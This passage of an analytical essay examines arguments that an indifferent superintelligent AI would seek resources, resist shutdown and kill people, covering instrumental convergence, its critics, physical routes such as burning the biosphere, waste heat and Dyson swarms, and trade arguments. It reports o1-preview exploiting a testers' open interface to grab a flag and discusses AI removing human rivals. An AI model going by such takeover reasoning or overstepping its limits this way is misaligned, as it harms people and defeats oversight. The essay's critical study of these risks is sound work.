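Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the premise with a harmless-sounding chess-playing robot. He predicts that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Its reasons would be the same as the paperclip maximizer's. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also on his site, mentions resources the robot could use, such as more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

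Omohundro also argues that advanced AIs will come to behave as if they were maximising something. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and waste its fuel, and others can exploit it. An AI able to rewrite itself would remove such weaknesses, and economic theory holds that an agent without them acts as if it were maximising a utility function. The theory doesn't determine which function, so even an agent that wants only one cup of tea can be consistent.

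*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's reasoning into mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into regions and supposes that the agent is indifferent to what happens in one of them. In the simplest example, each region contains bits that are 1, 0 or used up, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the other regions. Burning a bit uses it up permanently and gives the agent a unit of energy, which it can use to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, then under every optimal plan the agent burns all of the neglected region's bits, or all but one. It gains nothing from ruining the region itself, but each bit it burns there can provide the energy to make a 1 elsewhere.

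This is very bad for any people living in the neglected region, but the result depends on there being plenty of 0s elsewhere for the agent to correct. If there were only two, the agent could correct them by burning two bits and would have no reason to burn the rest. Similarly, the general theorem guarantees that the agent will exploit the region if the resources there let it do better than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore prove that an indifferent agent takes what it has a use for, but not that a real AI would keep finding uses. They also acknowledge that no real system can always find the best possible plan, as their agent does. They suggest that one way to avoid the danger is not to build AIs that maximise a utility function.

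### Why training might produce ambitious AIs

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* begins with a commercial argument that real AIs would keep wanting more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. Easygoing AIs might well exist, but developers would keep replacing them until they got one that wasn't easygoing.

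His other reason concerns how developers train AI to solve hard problems. The example is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview, in which the model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text. A bug in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the flag.

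OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and this taught the model to notice its errors, back up and look for another route. Yudkowsky calls this "going hard", and doubts that developers can get the problem-solving ability without it. He compares it to the way the chess engine Stockfish fights for every pawn. A version that gave away a pawn when safely ahead could win just as often, but it would be no simpler to build. Companies say they want AI to cure cancer and ageing, and he doesn't think an AI could do that without being tenacious.

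The o1 example supports part of premise 3. An AI that will take an unintended route to a flag may also take computers or money that nobody meant it to have, if they would help with a harder task. But an AI that tries very hard to finish a task may not want more once it has finished. The model needed only one flag, and Stockfish does not start another game after it wins.

Commercial pressure could lead companies to build AIs with open-ended goals. Yudkowsky expects that an AI that does more will always be a little more profitable, and a company might want one to run a business or a research programme with no natural end. He also warns against taking comfort from people who seem to have little ambition, because nobody has ever offered them the universe and we do not know what they would do with it.

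### Goals with a limit

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with only closed-ended goals would not necessarily be safe, because even if it would at some point have enough, its goals don't limit how hard it tries to get there.

Suppose an AI wants exactly 1,000 paperclips. It makes them, counts them and is 99.9% sure it has the right number. If it is trying to maximize its chance of success, it has a reason to count again, then to build better sensors, then to guard the paperclips against theft. Each step uses more resources for a smaller gain, but an AI that cares about nothing else has no reason to stop while any gain is left.

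One remedy is satisficing, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the suggestion to Herbert Simon in 1956. If the paperclip maker accepted a 99% chance of success, it would stop after the first count.

Both they and Yudkowsky reply that a satisficer might build a maximiser. The satisficer's goal doesn't rule this out, because an ambitious successor that makes success almost certain also meets the lower standard. Yudkowsky imagines a very lazy person who can create energetic genies, and says that creating them may be the laziest thing to do.

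This shows that satisficing allows a disaster, but not that it makes one likely. A satisficer has many adequate plans to choose from. If it picks the easiest and its task is to make 1,000 paperclips, it will order some wire and make them rather than design a new AI. If its task is to cure ageing, the easiest adequate plan might be to hand the work to a more capable successor. Satisficing may therefore offer the least protection on the problems that companies most want AI to solve.

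Yudkowsky also replies that training might leave an AI with a jumble of a hundred goals. He thinks a goal that covers everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, so at least one of the hundred would probably have no such limits. The AI could then always advance that goal a little further by spending a little more energy.

This argument is more convincing if unlimited goals are common. If each of the agent's hundred goals had an independent 5% chance of being unlimited, there would be a 99% chance of at least one unlimited goal. If each had a 0.1% chance, there would be about a 10% chance. These figures are invented, and the chances would not really be independent, since the same training produces all the goals. Even if one goal is unlimited, another might count against causing great upheaval, and it could outweigh the small gains that the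 unlimited goal offers.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that accounts of convergence treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Humans and other evolved agents don't have a single utility function, so advanced AI may not have one either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a similar objection, that training might produce a bundle of competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. They answer that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work must be able to plan, and an AI that plans will recognise how useful resources are. Even habits could be dangerous, since training keeps the ones that bring success. This reply makes it plausible that a less orderly AI would still seek resources, but gives little indication of how much it would seek.

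A limited goal would not make an AI harmless if people threatened to interfere with it. An AI with an hour's work left has some reason to prevent anyone from switching it off during that hour. This danger follows from premise 4 and does not depend on premise 3. But it ends when the work does, and killing everyone would be an excessive way to protect an hour's work.

### What the philosophers dispute

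For a long time this debate relied much more on argument than on evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of misaligned AI systems seeking power, though Hadshar thought the conceptual case was strong. Several philosophers have since argued that the conceptual case is weaker than it looks.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. The mildest is that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other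 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

That example is a bigger problem for half B than for half A. Premise 2 already assumes an AI that gives other people's welfare no weight, so the AI lacks one of the main things that keep Thorstad out of the bank. He is still right that someone has to show how much power such an AI would want.

The best-known attempt to prove something like this is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. The proof relies on counting outcomes. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one requires staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general result, that for most ways of shuffling the values among the outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping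 more options open.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the one leads to the other. Another replaces the single shutdown outcome with Dreamland, an imaginary, huge network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and from which it can never return. The same way of counting outcomes then implies that most AIs would go to Dreamland and stay there. If they would, the danger is easy to avoid. If they would not, because a sensible AI would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to an AI's behaviour.

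Thorstad's remaining objection is that developers do not hand out values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If he added blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but the longer list would not make his upbringing any more likely to have given him criminal values. In the same way, we cannot work out how often training produces goals that reward endless growth by counting how many such goals are possible. We need evidence about training, and Yudkowsky at least tries to supply some with his argument about hard problems.

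J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, although he grants the assumption that the AI's desires are random. He uses decision theory to work out what such an agent would tend to choose. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that the agent would lean towards keeping its present desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but that neither is guaranteed. By Thorstad's account, Gallow doubts that this would lead an AI to disempower people, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. Wanting options is also different from wanting to secure them as much as possible. Concluding from these biases that an AI would be dangerous requires a further assumption about what it wants.

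Two recent papers reply to Gallow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that he mostly analyses single decisions, while a dangerous AI would make a long series of them, in which power gained early can be useful many times. *The Veto Variable* treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and assumes only the two biases that Gallow accepts. Both replies identify some reason for an AI to resist human control, but neither shows that it would want ever more matter and energy.

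Nathaniel Sharadin objects to the "always" in premise 3. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Some power may be much better than none, but an AI choosing between a moderate and an extreme amount will not generally make its goal more likely to succeed by taking the extreme amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this fails for open-ended goals, which more power can always advance, and that an AI far superior to people could gain extra power with little effort. It could seek power and also use more direct means, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. The disagreement is thus largely about whether the AI's goals would be open-ended.

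Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) criticise another part of instrumental convergence, the idea that a rational agent would protect its goals from change. Their objection, which they call the timing problem, is that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If an AI gives up its paperclip goal on Tuesday, it is not failing to take the means to any of its goals when it makes no paperclips on Wednesday.

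A defender can reply that the AI makes the choice on Tuesday, when it still wants paperclips and can foresee that there will be fewer of them. Omohundro reasons this way when he writes that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise your own and not some other. Even if the timing problem is real, premise 3 could be true, because an AI might want more resources for whichever goal it has at the time. The objection is stronger against predictions that an AI will stick to one project for centuries or fight any attempt to correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that AIs would be catastrophically hard to switch off.

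### Minsky's thought experiment and the 2026 proof

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came up with a test case for premise 3. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report that he speculated an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In Bostrom's 2014 version, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium" to get as much computing power as possible.

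The goal in Minsky's example has nothing to do with people and appears to have a definite end. The AI would still seek more resources, because it can't predict how long the search for a proof will take. Until it finds one, another computer may improve its chances or shorten the wait.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

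The work looked very different from Minsky's story. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a staff member telling an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude did not find a proof, but it improved a long-standing result about how many of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof then came out of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which cites Quanta Magazine. Alpöge recalls that he guided the work to the right setting by combining two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

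Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power they used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. It may have been a great deal, but it was far less than a planet's worth. This counts against one assumption behind the thought experiment, that a famously hard intellectual problem would require resources on that scale. An AI that had seized the Earth to prove the hypothesis would have taken far more than it needed.

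The proof doesn't refute premise 3, because an AI at the start of the search could not have known how few resources it would need. The proof also didn't test an agent like Minsky's. Claude worked with a mathematician who chose the direction, it had no way to seize the Earth, and there is no evidence that proving the hypothesis was its only final goal. People would have expected the Earth to survive whether or not they accepted half A.

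Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that developers can reliably test, including improvements to AI itself. He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. Williams allows that Yudkowsky may be right, but also considers the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. This disagreement is about premise 1, since it concerns how close AI is to being able to overpower people. It does not settle what an AI would want, because an extremely capable AI could still want very little.

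After the proof came out, Alpöge wrote that the method also settles a more general form of the hypothesis and that he expects it to settle a further extension with more time. This is more relevant to premise 3, because it fits Yudkowsky's view that people will keep asking AI for more, even if each request has an end.

The checking, however, did end. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right theorem, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities then declared "full confidence" and congratulated Alpöge. The mathematicians stopped there because they had other things to do. An AI whose only goal was to make it as certain as possible that the hypothesis had a valid proof could have kept writing new checkers and running them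 on more machines, each removing a little of the remaining doubt.

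## How people would die: matter, energy, sunlight, heat and the removal of rivals

Half A depends partly on physics, because its fourth premise is that the AI would have to give something up to keep people alive. Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an indifferent AI could burn living things for fuel, take the Sun's light for itself, or kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence. Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined" because he thinks it would happen even without the last reason. The routes differ enormously in how much the AI would gain and in how far its technology would have to surpass ours.

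### Matter

The world's eight billion or so people weigh about 400 million tonnes, roughly one part in fifteen trillion of the Earth's mass. If an AI turned the whole planet into machinery at a steady rate over one year, human bodies would provide enough material for about two millionths of a second of work.

The atoms in human bodies aren't rare either. Oxygen, carbon and hydrogen make up more than nine tenths of a human body. The oceans, which are almost entirely hydrogen and oxygen, weigh over three billion times as much as all people combined, and the carbon dissolved in them is about half a million times the amount in human bodies.

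Using those atoms would also take something like the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario, and one commenter on Soares's post doubted that anyone could make an efficient enough version. Taken literally, the line about atoms therefore describes the weakest route. An AI would have a use for human bodies as raw material only if it was already using up nearly everything around them, and by then people would have nowhere to live. Soares himself points out that an AI "doesn't need to consume your personal biomass to kill you".

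### Energy in living things

He next considers the energy in the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in plants. Burning dry plant matter releases roughly 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so the whole biosphere holds some 2 × 10²² joules. That would run human civilisation, which uses about 18 trillion watts (joules per second), for almost 40 years. The energy in human bodies alone would run it for about two days.

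The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so every 60 millionths of a second it emits as much energy as the biosphere contains.

Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. He is nearly right about land, which holds almost all the living carbon. Burning it would release about 150 million joules per square metre, roughly nine times the 16 million joules of sunlight that the ground receives on an average day. Averaged over the whole planet, including the nearly empty oceans, the ratio is a little under three.

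Another commenter pointed out that the trees took a long time to store this energy, so burning them would give a single boost rather than a lasting supply. Someone replied that an AI might as well take the boost and then put solar panels on the bare ground. People would not survive either step, because their food comes from the biosphere.

Soares has a similar answer for those who say that an AI would ignore the small amount of energy in the biosphere when it could have the Sun's. An indifferent AI could harvest both, and would have reason to as long as the biosphere held more energy than it would take to collect.

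This is a good reply, but it leaves out what else the machines could be doing. Suppose a robot can spend a day either felling trees that yield 10 units of energy or assembling solar panels that will yield 100. Felling the trees takes only 1 unit, so doing it passes Soares's test, but the AI would do better to build the panels. It would fell the trees once it had robots to spare. An AI whose factories build more robots would probably reach that point eventually, so the low yield may delay the felling without preventing it.

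Soares thinks an early boost could be worth having because the universe is expanding, and an AI that started sooner would reach more distant galaxies before they moved out of range. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the gain from burning the biosphere is a "rounding error" compared with the time an AI would save by letting its industry wreck the climate.

### Waste heat

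Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If industry adds 1% to the energy that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1% to restore the balance. The average surface temperature is about 288 °C above absolute zero, so the warming is about 0.7 °C.

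The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and 1% of this is about 65 times the power people use now. Releasing extra heat equal to 10% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 7 °C, and releasing 100% would warm it by more than 50 °C, to an average close to 70 °C. These figures leave out knock-on effects, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would make the warming worse.

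If an AI's industry started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year, it would take about six years to reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The heating would still be smaller than the warming people have already caused. Energy use would reach 10% a little over three years later, and 100% a little over three years after that. The land and the surface of the sea would warm within years, though the deep oceans would take far longer. Machines can tolerate temperatures that kill crops, so an AI would have less reason than people to stop early.

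Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because they mostly use light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. Panels of ordinary efficiency covering all the world's cropland would supply about 30 times present energy use. An AI would presumably fill the deserts first, but if its energy use doubled every year, that would delay the conflict over farmland by only a year or two.

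The heat problem comes from energy that would not otherwise reach the surface, such as nuclear power or power beamed down from space. Fuel would be plentiful, since fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release around 10³¹ joules, hundreds of millions of times the energy in the biosphere. An AI that wanted to use that energy quickly would have to overheat the Earth or do the work elsewhere.

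*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also treats industrial expansion as the probable cause of death if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive. One of its examples is boiling the oceans, though people would die of the heat long before the oceans boiled. Boiling them would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, nearly as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in a thousand years.

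### Lost sunlight

An AI could escape the Earth's heat limit by building in space, where it can keep adding surfaces that radiate heat away. Its obvious energy source there would be the Sun. Soares argues that an AI that "wraps the sun in a dyson sphere" will freeze the biosphere even without touching it.

The most detailed timetable comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on why we see no aliens. To show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, they work out how it might dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a very large set of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

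The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. These power machines that dig up material and throw it into space, where it becomes more collectors, which beam energy back to power more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch.
- A tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
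- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Progress is slow at first because the builders have few collectors.

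Mercury orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so the finished swarm would lie between the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight on Earth would look normal for about three decades and then fade within a few years, because the last large batches of material would need five more years to become collectors. By the same rule used for waste heat, losing 10% of the sunlight would cool the Earth by about 7 °C, slightly more than the difference between the coldest part of the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. With most of the light gone, crops could not grow at all. An AI would give up very little energy by leaving a gap in the swarm for the Earth, but a wholly indifferent one would need a reason other than concern for people to do it.

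A commenter on Soares's post called the Dyson sphere "total nonsense", partly because the solar system might not contain enough accessible material. There is at least enough material in total. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of the planet's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

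The paper's schedule is more doubtful. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises it in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat is a serious difficulty. If most of the work happens in four years and even 1% of the energy stays on Mercury as heat, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface below about 700 °C would make the job take more than a thousand years, unless the builders found a better way to shed heat.

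But builders could darken the Earth using only a small part of Mercury, which would avoid most of the heat. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, covering the entire sphere, would use only about a thousandth of the planet's mass, though struts and engines would add to this. The result depends much more on whether machines can copy themselves in space without human help. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that they can, on the general principle that builders can eventually automate any task. They add that the other details matter little, because such growth is so fast once it begins.

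### Removing rivals

Soares's remaining reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. He thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill people than to make everything it owns safe against whatever they build next, or to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building it.

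Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on indifference and malice with Yudkowsky, disputed this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the resources such an AI would have.

The numbers support him if the AI is advanced enough. A human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. If a guard needed no more power than a brain, five guards per person would use another 100 watts. Guards for the whole population would use about 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Guarding everyone would take a much larger share of an early AI's energy. If each person had only one guard, and it ran on a single chip drawing a kilowatt, as the most powerful AI chips do now, the guards would use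 nearly half as much energy as civilisation uses today.

Even an early AI might not need to watch everyone, because building a superintelligence takes a great deal of electricity and advanced chips that only a few factories make. One commenter suggested that destroying all human technology would be easier than killing all humans, since eight billion "cavemen" would not produce a rival any time soon. The commenter conceded that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. An AI that wrecked only the chip factories would do far less harm, though people would try to rebuild them.

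Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would have much to fear from people. It would be far better than people at building the next superintelligence, so it should worry mainly about whether its successors would share its goals. Someone answered that it could have both problems at once. That is true, but people would become less of a threat as the AI's lead over them grew.

The argument from rivals is therefore strongest for an AI that is powerful enough to win a war against humanity but not powerful enough to ignore it. Redwood Research likewise expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking power, because they would be less sure of winning by gentler means. It also notes that an AI may need human allies for a time, which would give it a reason for restraint. An AI may also need human workers, because if it killed everyone before robots could run the power stations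 and chip factories, it would soon lose the machines it runs on.

John Clark Levin thinks explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people passively, because they would fight back. With the yearly doubling in the heat example, they would have several years of obvious warning. If they could still resist, an AI set on expanding would have a reason to remove them before the heat or darkness did. The AI could then kill people deliberately, rather than as a side effect of industry, still without hating them.

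### Which routes need extreme technology

The table lists the routes by how much they depend on extreme technology, from least to most. The order is a rough judgement, especially near the top.

| Route | What the AI would need | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Removing rivals | Weapons or sabotage, and robots to replace human workers | Safety from people and from any AI they might build |
| Taking farmland | Ordinary solar panels, made and installed by automated industry | About 30 times present energy use |
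| Burning the biosphere | Ordinary machinery on a global scale | About 40 years of present energy use, once |
| Waste heat | Industry using thousands of times more energy than today's | Faster growth on Earth; the heat is a by-product |
| Lost sunlight | Factories that copy themselves in space | Up to about 10²⁶ watts |
| Using people's atoms | Machines that take matter apart and rebuild it very cheaply | One part in fifteen trillion of the Earth's mass |

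Someone who thinks Dyson swarms and nanotechnology are fantasy can therefore reject the last two rows and still have reason to worry about the others. But the routes that need the least technology are also the ones an AI could most easily pursue without killing everyone, by disabling chip factories or building in deserts. Extreme heat and darkness would kill nearly everyone unless the AI acted to prevent it, but they require an industry far larger than any that exists.

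The routes are also less independent than "overdetermined" suggests. Five of the six depend on premise 3, that the AI can always achieve its aims better with more resources. An AI with limited goals might still remove people who could interfere with its work, but it would not need the farmland, the forests, the fusion fuel, the Sun or anyone's atoms.

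## Whether an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone or trade with people

Many people who accept that a superintelligence might not care about them still expect to survive it. Some think the AI would find so much more matter and energy in space that it would not bother with the Earth. Others expect it to keep people alive because they would be useful as workers or trading partners.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

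Jürgen Schmidhuber, the AI researcher who pointed out that people do not exterminate ants, expects AIs to look beyond the Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said they would realise that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere", since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs.

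Yudkowsky answers this kind of reasoning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth, with a radius r of 6,400 kilometres and a distance d of 150 million kilometres from the Sun, receives r²/4d² of the Sun's light, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or half a billionth. An AI with limited goals might not want all the light, but one that did would give up that fraction of it by leaving a gap in its Dyson swarm for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, but he will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

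The comparison is meant to show only that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Arnault's wealth likewise means he could afford to spend $77 on a cookie, but it gives him no reason to do so. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive would not need a large solar system, because running every human body would take only about 800 billion watts, far less than the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

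Several commenters thought Arnault was a poor choice of example, because he has given about $100 million to charity. That is more than a million times $77, so it would have been right to guess that someone so rich would give something to the less fortunate. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that the vastness of space is not enough to save us, but it doesn't show that an AI would be unwilling to spare anything for us. If an AI had even a slight wish to keep people alive, the vastness of space would help a great deal, because the AI could do so with a tiny share of the resources available to it.

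Another commenter objected that the AI would gain very little by taking the Earth and would also lose something by doing so. People would fight back, and other AIs might come to distrust an AI that preyed on weaker agents. If these losses exceeded half a billionth of its income, the AI would do better to leave the Earth alone.

The arithmetic is fair, but the Earth's share of an AI's energy and people's ability to hurt the AI would shrink together. By the time the Earth supplies only half a billionth of the AI's energy, the AI has most of the Sun's output and people can do very little to hurt it. It also would not need to attack anyone, since its solar collectors would block the Earth's sunlight unless it made the effort to leave a gap. Earlier, people could do real damage, but the Earth would then be nearly everything the AI had.

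Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that people and AIs compete for land but thinks the competition will be temporary. He recalls that in 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in a flask with a single food supply, and one of them died out. Bardi expects AIs to avoid this outcome by moving to better energy sources in space, leaving most of the Earth to people, much as a treeline separates forest from grass. But people would have to survive the competition until then, and an AI might take the farmland or overheat the planet while building what it needed to leave.

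### Hot dogs and buns

Trade would give an AI a selfish reason to keep people alive, but Yudkowsky compares the idea to getting $77 out of Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, he would pay that much only if he couldn't buy one for less from someone else.

People who expect trade often cite the law of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo. According to this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

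| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total work without trade | Total work with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs it could make 22.5 buns. Sylvania could make only 15 buns in the time it needs for 10 hot dogs, so it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

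The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will continue to exist and that their existence deprives Freedonia of nothing. Suppose instead that they live on land that would save Freedonia two hours of work if Freedonia had it. Trading with Sylvania saves only one hour, so a selfish Freedonia would be better off having the land than having the Sylvanians to trade with.

Freedonia could demand a better rate of 20 hot dogs for its 30 buns. Sylvania would then work 50 hours, as many as it would without trade, and Freedonia would work 22. This saves Freedonia four hours, the most it can save without leaving Sylvania worse off than it would be alone. If the land is worth more than four hours of work to Freedonia, no exchange rate that benefits both countries would make Freedonia prefer trading to taking the land.

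Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Trade would save people only if they could use the sunlight that reaches Earth to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with that light, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

### Horses after the car

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports a common objection to his earlier argument that AI as capable as people would not make human labour worthless. The objection is that horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines in something, yet most of them still lost their jobs.

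*Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains how this can happen. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (5 tons for one mile, say), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. A farmer with one of each has three acres to plough and can hire out any spare capacity for transport. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of transport for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to move an extra 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of feeding and keeping the horse, the farmer does better without it.

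For a long time, new technology was good for horses. Railways took over long-distance transport but created so much local carrying that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Predictions that canals, railways or bicycles would replace the horse proved wrong. The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but this only slowed the decline.

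People never turned against horses, and many are very fond of them. But as the historian Matthew Lowenstein points out in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, they were not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to grow horse feed. He expects an AI with goals of its own to face the same incentive, even if it has no hostility towards people.

Yudkowsky's version, in which the horses go to glue factories, is harsher than what mostly happened. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, but federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only about 6% of that number. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines. An indifferent AI would not keep people the way those farmers kept their animals, though it might have no reason to hurry their deaths.

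Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often point out that AI has limits too. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that AI is short of computing power and people are short of time, and that this difference is enough to "keep humans in the picture". A commenter on Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* answered that if AI can do everything people can with fewer resources, it would make more sense to stop supporting people and use those resources for more AI.

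This test could be demanding. By a rough calculation, solar panels on all the world's cropland would supply nearly 70 kilowatts for each person alive, enough to run nearly 70 of today's most powerful AI chips. If the AI had enough chips to use all that power, a worker who lived on an average share of the cropland would have to be worth more to it than those chips. The AI might be able to feed people from factories using much less energy, but it would do so only if their work was worth at least as much to it as that energy.

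### Ants and cows

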